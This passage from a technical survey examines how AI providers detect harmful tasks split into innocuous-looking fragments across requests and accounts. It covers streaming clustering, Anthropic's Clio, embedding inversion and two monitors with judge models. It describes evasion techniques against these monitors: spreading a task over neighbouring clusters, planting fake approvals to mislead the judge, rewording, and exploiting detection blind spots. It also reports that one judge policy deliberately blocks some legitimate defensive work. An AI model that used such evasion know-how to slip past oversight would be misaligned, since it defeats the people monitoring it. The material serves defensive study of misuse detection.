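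Some of the new links were wrong. Before the change, the nearest neighbor of a tweet about a deal on the American debt ceiling was another tweet about the deal. Afterwards, it was a song lyric about a roof on fire, because the table paired "ceiling" with "roof". The researchers concluded that a paraphrase table's accuracy matters more than its completeness, but their evidence is rather noisy. Adding 20% random pairs raised the cost on news from 0.575 to 0.672, yet adding 30% lowered it to 0.565.

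Moran, McCreadie and colleagues returned to the problem of rewording in *Enhancing First Story Detection Using Word Embeddings* (2016). They used embeddings of single words, which can supply related words that no table lists. Encoders that embed a whole request handle rewording better, though they still miss some links between reworded requests.

### A billion tweets, and when to forget them

*Streaming Similarity Search over one Billion Tweets using Parallel Locality-Sensitive Hashing* (Sundaram, Turmukhametova and colleagues, 2013) describes a general search system rather than a story detector. The system holds 1.05 billion tweets in the memory of 100 machines and uses 16-bit keys in 780 tables. Computing 780 separate keys would take 12,480 bits per tweet, so the system computes 40 half-keys of 8 bits each and combines every possible pair, which takes only 320 bits. Because tables that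 share a half-key tend to miss the same neighbors, the 780 tables find somewhat fewer neighbors than 780 independent tables would.

Sundaram and colleagues searched for all tweets within 0.9 radians of the query (a cosine similarity of at least 0.62) and found 92% of them. On one machine with 10.5 million tweets, an average search made about 120,000 exact comparisons and took 1.4 milliseconds, while comparing the query with every tweet took 115 milliseconds. These times are averages over a large batch. To reach full speed, the system had to collect at least 30 searches at a time, which delayed each answer by about 45 milliseconds.

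Each search visited all 100 machines, so the cluster could handle only about 700 searches a second. Twitter received about 4,600 posts a second at the time, so running a search for every new post would have taken seven such clusters. At 34,700 requests a second, a provider would need 50 clusters, each with about 300 machines to hold a day's history. Modern machines are much faster, but a dense embedding of 768 numbers takes more work to compare than a tweet with an average of seven words.

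The two Twitter systems discard old posts differently. In the 2012 version of the story detector, a bucket holds at most 30% of the posts expected to reach it in a day. At a million posts a day, that is about 37 posts, or roughly seven hours' worth. Busier buckets discard posts sooner. If the robot builder asked about batteries on Monday and torque on Tuesday, the battery question would probably have left most of its buckets before the torque question arrived.

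Sundaram and colleagues criticize this method because each post sits in many buckets and is removed from them at different times, so it has no clear expiration time. A provider that promises to erase data after 30 days would have the same problem with it. Sundaram's system sends new tweets to four machines at a time. When all 100 machines are full, it wipes the four with the oldest tweets and refills them, so every tweet has a clear expiration time. New tweets become searchable only after a machine has collected a batch of 100,000, which could take 86 seconds at Twitter's rate. A search for posts related to a new one might therefore miss those from the same minute.

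*Fishing in the Stream* (2017) proposes a more gradual policy, in which the number of tables that store an item depends on the item's quality, age and current popularity. By the formula above, cutting an item from 70 tables to 32 would lower the chance of finding it at similarity 0.7 from 80% to 52%. A provider could use the same idea to remember suspicious requests for longer, but it would help little with fragments that look completely ordinary.

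### Order dependence and chaining

Even if the search found every neighbor, assigning each request once and never revisiting the decision would cause trouble. Suppose three unrelated people send these requests, and the threshold is 0.7:

- A: Which battery suits a small robot?
- B: Which battery suits an electric bicycle?
- C: How do I adjust the brakes on an electric bicycle?

Suppose requests A and B have a similarity of 0.78, B and C 0.75, and A and C 0.17. The first rule below is the Twitter one, which adds a post to its nearest neighbor's thread. The second compares each request with the clusters' centroids.

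| Order of arrival | Join the nearest request's cluster | Join the nearest centroid |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A, B and C together | A and B together, C alone |
| C, B, A | A, B and C together | B and C together, A alone |
| A, C, B | A and B together, C alone | A and B together, C alone |

In the first two rows, the Twitter rule puts the robot builder in a cluster with someone fixing their brakes. This is called chaining. At a threshold of 0.7, each link can cover an angle of up to 45.6°, so two links can join requests that have nothing in common. Chaining gets worse as traffic grows, because any two requests are more likely to have another that falls between them.

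The centroid rule prevents the chain here, but which request B is grouped with now depends on who wrote first. One way to remove this dependence is to merge all the clusters that a new request is close to, but then all six possible orders produce the chain. A provider might still accept some chaining, because an ordinary encoder may connect the robot's battery and torque questions only through a third request that mentions both batteries and motors.

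*Compact-Memory LLM Agents via Online Max-Member Clustering and Atom-Aware Packing* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much arrival order can matter. It tests ways of compressing an AI agent's history into a small memory by scoring the agent's answers to questions about that history. One method, online k-means, assigns each item to the nearest centroid and moves that centroid slightly toward the item. Across four random orders of the same material, the standard deviation of its score was 12% to 15% of the average with the two larger memories, but only about 1% with the smallest. For the paper's own clustering method, the standard deviation stayed below 2% of the average. These scores are for answers, so they measure the effect of order on the clusters only indirectly.

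### Streaming clustering in 2025 and 2026

Recent systems usually start from embeddings of whole texts, but better embeddings have not made one-pass grouping reliable. *Real-time News Story Identification* (2025) used a strong modern encoder, BGE-M3, and added articles to story clusters in batches of ten. It scored the clusters against human labels, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is roughly chance. Two online algorithms, DBSTREAM and TextClust, scored 0.16 and 0.17. Combining them with BERTopic, a topic-modeling library, raised the scores to 0.40 and 0.36, still well below methods that could process all the articles at once.

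One response is to stop clusters from drifting. *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News* (Kargarzadeh, Khaledian and colleagues, 2026) grouped 4.57 million financial articles into stories. The method first clusters each day's articles about a stock, linking only those with the same type of event and a similarity of at least 0.80. It then matches each day's clusters to running stories, using a centroid that is fixed when the story begins so that later coverage cannot pull the story toward a different subject. Expiry depends on the topic. A merger or lawsuit can stay open for up to 90 days, but market commentary closes after two. A provider has no stock symbol to narrow the search, and a fixed centroid would work against it when a task moves from one topic to another, because the torque question would never join a cluster that began with the robot's battery question.

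Other systems repair their clusters later. *LLM-Guided Lifecycle-Aware Clustering of Multi-Turn Customer Support Conversations* (2026) tracks how compact and well separated its clusters are. When one deteriorates, the system splits, merges or removes clusters with the help of a language model and leaves the rest unchanged. This could undo the chain in the example above without reprocessing everyone else's requests, but if the provider had already refused C's question, it could not undo the refusal.

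Language models can also supply the centroids. Diaz-Rodriguez (2025), in *Summaries as Centroids for Interpretable and Scalable Text Clustering*, periodically has a model summarize a sample of each cluster, embeds the summary, and uses the embedding in place of the average. A reviewer can read the summary, and the number of model calls depends on the number of clusters instead of the number of texts. On fixed collections, the share of texts in the right cluster rose modestly, from 66.2% to 67.9% for banking questions and from 77.3% to 80.2% for requests to a virtual assistant. In these tests the algorithm was given the correct number of clusters, which a provider would not know. The monitoring system for Ukrainian news and Telegram channels in *Online Density-Based Clustering for Real-Time Narrative Evolution Monitoring* (2026) uses a language model only to label and summarize clusters that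 a conventional algorithm has found.

*LLM-MemCluster* (2025) replaces the conventional clustering algorithm with a language model that reads the texts one at a time, keeps a memory of the clusters so far, and assigns each text to a cluster. Such a model might recognize that batteries and torque both relate to a robot, but a provider that receives 3 billion requests a day would have to run it on each one.

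## Clio: clustering a provider's conversations in batches

A provider that can wait before acting can collect conversations for a week or two and cluster them all together, instead of placing each request as it arrives. Anthropic does this with Clio, a tool it published in December 2024 and renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026. According to *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), researchers use the tool to learn what people do with Claude without reading their conversations, and Anthropic's safety staff use it to look for misuse, including misuse spread over many accounts.

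### From conversations to named clusters

Clio takes a random sample of conversations and processes it in five steps:

1. A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, reads each conversation and answers a fixed question about it in at most two sentences. The usual question is what the user wants overall. The model has instructions to leave out personal details and all proper nouns.
2. An encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2, turns each answer into a vector of 768 numbers.
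3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the vectors into clusters.
4. A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads 50 summaries from each cluster and the 50 closest summaries outside it, then writes a name and a description that set the cluster apart.
5. The larger model groups similar clusters under broader headings, and repeats this until the top level is short enough to browse. A run on 100,000 conversations might have 1,000 clusters under 100 headings, and those under 10 more.

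K-means requires the number of clusters, k, to be set in advance. It picks k starting points and assigns every conversation's vector to the nearest one. Then it moves each point to the average of the vectors assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Each round assigns every conversation again, so the order of arrival doesn't affect the result, unlike in the Twitter system, although the choice of starting points does. K-means also puts every conversation in exactly one cluster, including conversations that don't fit anywhere.

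Since Clio compares summaries instead of the users' own words, rewording should matter less. The two versions of the robot builder's battery question would probably get almost the same summary. But a summary can lose the detail that connects two fragments. If the battery, torque and calibration questions all mentioned the same brand of motor, the first step would remove the brand before Clio compared the questions.

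The question used in the first step determines which conversations count as similar. Asking about the topic groups conversations about batteries together, while asking about the user's prompting style groups conversations from people who use the same template.

Clio has two more safeguards when it is used for research. It drops any cluster with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any remaining descriptions that contain private information.

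### Accuracy and cost

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 broad subjects such as financial planning, spread evenly over 15 languages. Clio formed its clusters without being given the subjects, then assigned each cluster to one of them. It put 94% of the conversations under the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set covering 18 harmful subjects, it put 84% under the right one. The researchers attributed the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which also lowered the quality of the test conversations, and partly to overlap between subjects.

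Each subject had about a thousand conversations on average, so these figures measure how well Clio recovers large topics, not whether five related conversations would get their own cluster.

Anthropic's staff also checked real conversations by hand. They judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate, and found that about 3% of the conversations in a typical cluster didn't clearly belong there. Most of the inaccurate summaries left out some of the requests in long conversations about several topics. The model tended to keep the more harmful requests, so a fragment that looks harmless could still be left out.

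To measure privacy, the researchers had a model grade 5,000 conversations from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody). About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5% after the summary step. No cluster description scored below 4. The model graded about 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly, but the researchers had created half of those by inserting fictional private details, and real leaks may be harder to spot.

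Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, of which $45 pays for the summaries. (Their figure for naming the clusters looks too low. Reading 100 summaries of 100 tokens for each of 1,000 clusters takes 10 million tokens, not the 1 million they list, and would bring the total to about $76.)

If the 3 billion daily requests in the earlier estimates came in conversations of five requests each, there would be 600 million conversations a day. Clustering all of them would cost about $107 million a year at the published rate, compared with $17 million for searching a month of history with DiskANN. Clustering a 1% sample would cost about $1 million a year, which is a good reason to work from samples.

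### The misuse it found

Tamkin and colleagues describe three real cases. In the first, many accounts asked Claude for search engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were working together, and removed them. The accompanying blog post, Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), dates this to late September 2024 and describes the accounts as automated. In the second case, many accounts used one elaborate prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. In the third, heavy traffic from several accounts led staff to people reselling access to Claude.

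Several of these networks used formats that a search for matching strings would have missed, so embeddings helped. Still, the accounts in the first two cases were sending many versions of one request, which are easy to link, and the clusters were large. None of the three cases involved a task split into dissimilar pieces. Tamkin and colleagues also don't report how many accounts each network had, or how many suspicious clusters turned out to be innocent, so the cases aren't enough to calculate recall or a false positive rate.

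Anthropic also used Clio to check its existing classifiers, which judge one conversation at a time. A model rated 500,000 conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, and the researchers compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

The researchers looked for mistakes where Clio and the classifiers disagreed. The classifiers often missed sexually explicit material when users asked to have it translated. They flagged only 31% of a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes, and 60% of a cluster of requests for novels with extreme sexual and violent content. They also wrongly flagged people improving their own résumés, programmers asking about security or networking, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing their characters' combat statistics.

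This comparison treats the model's ratings as correct. On a sample of 200 conversations, they had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human ratings, which is good, but some of the "mistakes" could still be the model's own. The comparison would also miss a split task. The robot builder's questions would get a low rating and no flags, so the two methods would agree about them.

### Minimum sizes and small groups

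In research runs, the minimum cluster size protects people whose conversations are unusual enough to identify them by removing small clusters, but this also hides small groups of fragments. If the minimum were 50 accounts, no one would see a cluster containing only the robot builder's three accounts. The rule counts accounts, not people, so a cluster of 60 accounts belonging to one person would pass.

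Anthropic doesn't apply these minimums when it uses Clio for safety. It also skips the audit of the descriptions, and a small number of authorized staff can trace the results back to accounts. A cluster of three suspicious conversations would therefore be kept, but k-means would probably never produce it. With 1,000 clusters for 100,000 conversations, the average cluster has 100 members. K-means would group the battery question with other questions about batteries and the torque question with physics homework, and neither cluster's name would suggest a robot.

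Even if all three questions landed in one cluster, the sample given to the model that names it might not include them. In a cluster of 500 conversations, a sample of 50 would include all three about one time in a thousand. Sampling at the start lowers the odds further. If Clio processes 1% of conversations, it has about a 0.03% chance of receiving at least two of the three, whereas a spam network with 10,000 conversations would still contribute about 100.

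A larger k would make smaller groups more likely to form their own clusters. But with clusters of 100, the 600 million conversations above would produce 6 million cluster descriptions a day, far more than staff could review. Tamkin and colleagues keep their values of k secret because an attacker could use them to work out how much coordinated activity could occur without forming a distinct cluster. They also acknowledge that Clio is not useful for rare behavior, however serious, and that it may miss misuse spread over several requests to different models.

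### Clio in 2026

Anthropic has since let outsiders use the tool. Its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each group wrote its own questions for about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 and received only the clusters and counts. Some clusters described people breaking Anthropic's rules, and the company passed the aggregated results to its safety team. Anthropic withheld or edited less than 5% of the clusters in each study, including those describing how users had got around its safeguards.

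Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), written for these researchers, describes clustering limits that also affect searches for linked accounts. Small differences in how Claude words its summaries can split one topic across several clusters, and one cluster can combine several small topics. About 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover more than one topic, but each conversation gets only one cluster. Two runs on the same data give different clusters, so fragments grouped together in one run might well be scattered in the next.

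Cluster names can also mislead. Clio's prompts ask for clear descriptions of harmful behavior, and Claude tends to find such behavior, so it may name a cluster of ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". A reviewer who trusted the name would suspect everyone in the cluster. In 2024, Anthropic's policy was to take no automatic action against accounts based on a cluster, and these errors are a good reason to keep that policy.

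Before publishing the results of the pilot, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify someone from them. The specialists couldn't identify anyone, but they did connect one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic now plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster, which will make the published clusters safer but even less informative about small groups.

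*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) disputes that the audit settles whether Clio protects privacy. The paper tests a local copy of Clio on synthetic medical chats mixed with real ones from a public dataset. The attacker could plant conversations in the data and knew the target's age, gender and one symptom. With Claude models and 1,000 chats, the attacker learned the target's disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% when guessing from the known facts alone. With 100,000 chats, a more cautious attacker who knew five symptoms got an answer for only 2% of targets, but every answer was correct.

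Anthropic considers such an attack far too difficult to be worth attempting. The attacker wouldn't know which dates or questions a study would cover, and the planted conversations would have to be randomly sampled from very heavy traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that people close to an outside research team could know more, and that malicious actors already put huge numbers of conversations into Claude. The results at 100,000 chats suggest that the risk to any one person in a large run is small, but there is no proof that Clio keeps it small. Tamkin and colleagues considered formal guarantees, such as differential privacy, hard to apply to free-text descriptions, whereas Annamalai and colleagues point to a similar system, Urania, that offers them.

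### Recovering text from stored vectors

A store built to link accounts can't use the safeguards for research, because it has to lead back to particular accounts. Deleting the texts and keeping only their embedding vectors would still leave much of the content recoverable. In 2023 Morris and colleagues trained one model to guess a text from its embedding and another to correct the guess by comparing the guess's embedding with the original. In their best setting, they recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly.

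In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) applied the method to newer encoders and to texts of 60 to 80 characters, a little longer than the robot builder's questions. They counted a text as recovered if the reconstruction matched it, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

| Encoder | General instructions recovered | Health-related instructions recovered |
|---|---|---|
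| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 24.5% | 47.4% |
| Mistral's mistral-embed | 18.5% | 31.6% |
| GTR-base, an older public encoder | 11.1% | 14.8% |

The higher rates for health questions may come from stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of". The study did not cover clinical notes or all-mpnet-base-v2, the encoder in Clio. An inexact match can still reveal what a request was about, and the recovered prose in this study was mostly close in meaning to the original.

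Clio's vectors should reveal less because they encode a summary that omits names. TwinGate and the other systems that embed requests directly would lack this protection. Adding random noise to the vectors doesn't solve the problem. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) presents a method that recovers a text's meaning without training a new model for each encoder, and the method fails only when the noise is strong enough to spoil the search too.

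Keeping the encoder private should help more. Every published method surveyed in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) needs either access to the encoder or some material leaked from the store. Anyone can download all-mpnet-base-v2, but a provider that trained its own intent encoder could keep it on its own servers. An employee or intruder with access to both the encoder and the store could still recover text, so a provider should protect the vectors as carefully as the requests and delete both at the same time.

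### Requests that a provider can't keep

Retention terms therefore limit how far back a linking system can look. Anthropic's terms vary by product. According to *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Anthropic deletes API requests and answers within 30 days, unless it needs them longer to enforce its rules or comply with the law. The longer of the two cost estimates above uses the same period. An attacker who sent the battery question through the API in January and the torque question in March would leave the system no pair to link.

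Consumer conversations can last longer, since Anthropic (2025) extended retention to five years for consumers who let it train models on their chats. But anyone can delete a conversation, and according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company then removes it from storage within 30 days. Anthropic has kept flagged material longer. In mid-2024, its *How long do you store personal data?* allowed up to two years for consumer prompts that its classifiers had flagged and seven years for the classifiers' scores. Neither exception would preserve a fragment that looked harmless when it arrived.

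Some traffic never enters the store because businesses can sign zero-retention agreements, under which the provider doesn't keep their requests after answering them. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on some API traffic for safety investigations but left out trusted organizations with such agreements. The 2026 pilot left out all Team, Enterprise and API customers, so its published results don't cover business traffic.

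Anthropic has narrowed this gap for its most sensitive models. Since June 9, 2026, it has required 30-day retention for its Mythos-class models on every platform that offers them, so it can review their use for safety. The rule also applies to future models that Anthropic judges similarly capable. Requests to its other models stay under the earlier terms, and a less capable model can answer many fragments.

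If the agreement allowed it, a provider could compare a zero-retention request with its stored vectors before discarding the request. If the robot builder sent the calibration question last, through a company with a zero-retention agreement, the system could link it to the two earlier questions. But if the battery question came first through that company, the system would have discarded it by the time the torque question arrived and couldn't link the two.

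## Online clustering with a judge for suspicious clusters

A batch run like Clio's can reveal misuse only after the model has answered. To refuse a fragment in time, a provider has to store evidence as requests arrive and check it before each answer. In 2025 Brown and colleagues tested this approach for one user at a time on their benchmark, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD). The group's 2026 monitor extends the idea to clusters of requests from many accounts.

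### Keeping each user's most suspicious requests

BSD consists of the 50 biology questions described earlier and 15 more on cybersecurity. Brown and colleagues had GPT-4.1 produce them by rewriting multiple-choice questions from WMDP, an existing test of hazardous knowledge, into more dangerous ones. They checked the new questions for refusals and difficulty, and kept only those for which several capable models agreed on the answer, using that agreement in place of an expert's answer key. About 1% of the biology candidates passed.

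Detectors had to distinguish pieces of split BSD questions from pieces of ordinary WMDP questions, which models answer without refusing. Both sets cover similar subjects, so this is harder than picking the BSD pieces out of everyday traffic. The researchers scored detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random harmful item above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, scored 0.60 on single requests, and 0.76 after training on a fifth of the data.

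The buffer defense scores every request a user sends with the trained classifier and keeps the 30 highest-scoring requests from a history of up to 400. When a new request arrives, a language model reads this buffer, starting with the most suspicious entry, and labels the user harmful or benign. If the label is harmful, the system refuses everything the user sends afterwards. The buffer raised AUC from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard as the reader, and from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model.

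A simpler design would keep each user's latest 30 requests, but a run of harmless requests would then push the fragments out. The buffer holds on to a fragment as long as fewer than 30 other requests outscore it, which depends on the classifier. At an AUC of 0.76, about 24% of harmless requests outscore a fragment on average. In a history of 400, that is about 96 requests, more than three times what the buffer can hold. (Everyday questions would probably score lower than the biology questions in this test, so a real buffer should lose fewer fragments.)

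Brown and colleagues also report precision, the share of flags that are correct, at a threshold set to catch 90% of the harmful items. The paper's false positive rate column equals one minus precision in every row, so it gives the share of flags that were wrong, not the share of benign items that the system flagged.

| Share of a harmful user's requests that are harmful | Precision, judging single requests | Precision, judging users by their buffers |
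|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 400 | 0.4% | 18.4% |
| 1 in 4,000 | under 0.1% | 17.4% |

The last row is a reason to doubt the buffer's apparent near-immunity to dilution. If those histories were also at most 400 requests long, about nine in ten "harmful" users had sent no harmful request at all. A detector could catch 90% of them only by flagging nearly everyone, and its precision would then equal the share of harmful users in the test. Precision is about as low in the first row, so the buffer may have done little better than flagging nearly everyone in any row. At least four in five flags were wrong in every row, and the researchers acknowledge that dilution considerably raised false positives for every classifier they tried.

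### From users to clusters

The buffer fails if the fragments come from several accounts. However, Brown and colleagues point out that an attacker needs money and effort to open new accounts, especially if the provider verifies identities or payment methods.

The 2026 monitor by Brown and colleagues keeps a buffer for each cluster instead of each user, so finding the right buffer takes an embedding and a search rather than an account lookup. This also changes how dilution works. If the robot builder asked a hundred questions about cooking, they would go to other clusters and crowd nothing out, but strangers asking about motors could now fill the buffer that held the torque question. Because a cluster's buffer contains requests from many people, it can't be used to show that any one of them is an attacker. The monitor therefore refuses only the current request and leaves the account open.

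### How a request reaches the judge

Brown and colleagues designed their monitor for agents, programs that take many actions on a user's behalf. It checks each new request or action. First, a standard monitor, a language model that reads only the current conversation, scores the request or action from 0 to 1 for suspiciousness. In most of the experiments, a Voyage AI encoder then turned the conversation so far into a vector.

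The system compares this vector with the centroid of every cluster. If no centroid meets a set similarity threshold, the request starts a new cluster with its vector as the centroid. Otherwise the request joins the closest cluster and shifts its centroid slightly. The system also adds the request and its score to the cluster's buffer, unless an identical entry is already there. When requests repeatedly land near the same two clusters, the system merges the two clusters. Merging repairs some of the splits that one-pass clustering causes, but it can also lengthen the chains that one-pass clustering forms.

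Brown and colleagues describe how clusters merge but give no rule for when they expire. DenStream, one of the older algorithms they build on, reduces the weight of each item as it ages and deletes a cluster once its total weight falls too low. A provider that deletes requests after 30 days would need an expiry rule for the buffers and for the centroids, which are averages that still reflect deleted requests.

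Most requests never reach the judge, a second language model. The system calls it when the current request scores high, but not high enough to refuse outright. It also calls the judge when the request's cluster has collected enough suspicious requests from other accounts, even if the request itself looks harmless. To check for this, the system adds up the highest scores in the buffer and compares the total with a threshold. It also requires a minimum number of entries above a certain score, so one alarming request can't trigger a review of the whole cluster.

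Suppose, using invented values, that the system adds up a cluster's top three scores and requires a total of at least 1.5, with each score at least 0.4. A cluster with scores of 0.55, 0.5 and 0.5 has a total of 1.55 and goes to the judge. A cluster with scores of 0.9, 0.35 and 0.3 has the same total but doesn't go to the judge, because two of its scores are below 0.4. If the robot builder's three questions scored 0.05 each, they wouldn't trigger a review even if they all landed in one cluster. The monitor combines weak signals, so it needs fragments that look at least slightly suspicious.

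The method also needs fragments that resemble one another. Agent transcripts probably help because they are long, and transcripts from the same task tend to share more text than three short questions about batteries, torque and calibration.

### What the judge reads

The judge receives a structured summary of the cluster and the most suspicious entries from the cluster's buffer, ordered by score. Each entry has a score, a session identifier and a shortened transcript. Because the judge sees these entries rather than the whole cluster, the cluster looks more suspicious to it than it is.

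Brown and colleagues instruct the judge to decide first whether the evidence comes from one session or several. Similar harmful steps in different sessions count as stronger evidence than repetition within one. The judge should refuse if several sessions together form a coherent attack, or if one prompt in an already suspicious series contains a concrete harmful step. It should allow isolated, defensive or educational requests, and it should not refuse just because a request mentions a vulnerability or a security contest. The judge must also treat the scores as hints and ignore any instructions inside the transcripts. It returns a harmfulness score and a decision to allow or deny.

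Giving more weight to evidence from several sessions makes sense if one attacker is behind them, but the session identifiers given to the judge don't show whether the sessions belong to one person. Several security engineers doing similar legitimate work would also appear as several sessions. According to the instructions, the policy is deliberately conservative and can block legitimate defensive work.

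### Results on simulated traffic

To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues hid attack transcripts among ordinary ones from coding agents and web assistants. The attacks were 50 automated attempts at security puzzles, each split across separate conversations. There were either 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, so a stream with 272 harmful conversations contained up to 27,200 harmless ones. They repeated the test five times with new samples of harmless traffic. GPT-4.1 mini was the judge for both the clustering monitor and the standard monitor they compared it with.

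An attack counts as caught if the monitor refuses any of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard, looser threshold | 85.0% | 9.01% |
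| 100 | Clustering, looser thresholds | 85.0% | 4.30% |

In the larger stream, clustering caught about 11 percentage points more of the attacks than the standard monitor at the same false positive rate. To catch 85% of the attacks, it interrupted fewer than half as many harmless conversations. Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows, although the table doesn't show this clearly because the two streams have different false positive rates.

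The clustering monitor also caught attacks earlier. The researchers counted the attacker's turns before the first refusal of a harmful turn, using the full length of the attack if the monitor missed it. On their measure for the slowest cases in the larger stream, the count fell by almost a third, from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4. An attacker can still get a lot of help in 25 steps, and an attack that needs only five would often finish before the monitor reacted.

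The false positive rates are high for a real service. In the stream with 27,200 harmless conversations, the monitor interrupted 4.30% of them, or about 1,170. Even if it had also interrupted all 272 harmful conversations, 81% of the interruptions would have affected people doing nothing wrong. At the lower rate of 1.47%, the share would be at least about 60%. If a provider had 600 million conversations a day, the estimate used earlier for Clio, a monitor with the lower rate would interrupt about 8.8 million harmless conversations a day.

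The rate on general traffic should be lower, because most real conversations look less like hacking than coding sessions do and the test policy banned security puzzles that many providers would allow. But harmful conversations would also be far rarer than one in a hundred, so a provider would need much stricter thresholds. Sun and colleagues adapted the design to use a small judge and strict limits on false blocks, and their version blocked nothing.

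### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Six people also spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor. They could see its suspiciousness scores and cluster assignments, and they made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user names. Brown and colleagues used the results to fix two faults. First, attackers could sometimes delay the review by spreading one task over several neighboring clusters. The final version therefore checks a request against a set of related clusters instead of only the closest. Second, ambiguous requests stayed in the buffers too long and caused false positives, so the researchers removed duplicates and showed the judge only the highest-scoring entries.

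The system removes only exact duplicates, because it identifies them by a hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if any character changes. If a company's script sent the same harmless request a thousand times with different customer names, each version could take up a separate place in the buffer.

The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which it wasn't designed for. People trying to break the model's safeguards reused variants of the same prompt under different names, so their attempts ended up in the same clusters. The monitor flagged requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within one conversation, the flagging rate stopped rising after the first few thousand tokens. The attempts came from six people attacking a fixed set of tasks for two months. They probably repeated themselves more than real attackers would, so the benefit may be smaller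 in practice.

The monitor caught 82% of the 644 sessions in which attackers tried to mislead the judge with fake approvals and similar text. It caught all 29 sessions that split a task within one conversation, although a standard monitor usually catches those too.

### What the two stages cost

Brown and colleagues split the compute for a request into the standard monitor's score, the search for the closest cluster, and the judge if the request reaches it. The search takes little compute because there are far fewer clusters than requests. Suppose a day's 3 billion requests formed clusters of 1,000 on average. Each new request would then need 3 million comparisons instead of 3 billion, and all the day's searches would use about a third of one H100's capacity. With clusters of 10, they would need about 32 H100s. If the number of clusters grew in proportion to traffic, the compute for these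 searches would still grow with the square of traffic, as it does for exact search, but from a much lower starting point.

The standard monitor has to read every request, so the two-stage design saves money only on the judge. GPT-4.1 mini was both monitor and judge in the experiments, but a provider could use a smaller model as the monitor. By the estimates used earlier, an 8-billion-parameter model reading 1,000 tokens per request would cost about $80,000 a day. Embedding the same text would add around $1,100.

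A call to the judge costs more because the judge reads several transcripts. Suppose that it reads 10,000 tokens per call and costs $0.40 per million tokens, or 0.4 cents a call. The daily bill is then

N × (f + e × j),

where N is the number of requests a day, f is the first-stage cost per request, e is the share of requests that go to the judge, and j is the price of one call. The table uses 3 billion requests a day and leaves out the small cost of embedding and search.

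| Share sent to the judge | Calls a day | Judge's bill a day | Total with first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 million | $12,000 | $92,000 |
| 1% | 30 million | $120,000 | $200,000 |
| 5% | 150 million | $600,000 | $680,000 |
| 100% | 3 billion | $12 million | $12.1 million |

If the provider sent 1% of requests to the judge, the system would cost about $73 million a year, compared with $4.4 billion for sending every request. The judge becomes the larger expense once it receives more than about 0.7% of requests. Below that, a cheaper first stage saves more than a cheaper judge. A judge that costs ten times as much would fit the same budget only if it received a tenth as many requests. That would require stricter thresholds, so the system would miss some attacks that the better judge could recognize. Agent transcripts can be many times longer than 1,000 tokens, which would raise the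 first-stage cost in proportion.

Brown and colleagues don't give a dollar cost or the exact share of requests that went to the judge. They report that the monitor added negligible delay for about 99% of traffic, which suggests that the share was around 1%. Users whose requests go to the judge have to wait for it, and many of them will be people whose harmless work resembles an attack.

The share could also rise over time. If entries leave a buffer only when higher scores replace them, the total of its highest scores can never fall. Suppose a busy cluster receives 1,000 harmless requests a day from different accounts, and 2% score above 0.5. The buffer would collect three such requests in less than four hours on average. With the example thresholds, every request in that cluster would go to the judge from then on. A provider could prevent this by comparing a cluster's recent scores with what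 is normal for that cluster, or by deleting entries after a few days, though deleting them would make slow attacks easier to miss.

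## Intent-aligned retrieval and the effect of paraphrase

In August 2026, Liao and colleagues published the defense mentioned earlier, which uses an intent encoder to find related requests and a guard model to judge them. The guard model is a general-purpose language model instructed to act as a safety classifier. A fragment doesn't have to look suspicious on its own, whereas it does for the clustering monitor of Brown and colleagues. But the encoder has to find the right neighbors, even if the attacker has reworded them.

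### Training the encoder on split tasks

Liao and colleagues started from all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the small encoder with 22 million parameters, and an earlier study's collection of tasks split into fragments. The collection's training set had 1,548 tasks, half of them harmful, and 9,588 fragments. The researchers added 600 harmful tasks and used the language model Qwen3-8B to write three paraphrases of each original fragment. They called the trained encoder IntentAlign-MiniLM.

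Each training step draws 256 tasks and picks two fragments from each. The two fragments of one task form a positive pair, which the encoder should place close together. Every pairing with a fragment of another task in the batch is a negative, which it should place far apart. For each positive pair, the training procedure computes

loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ)) ],

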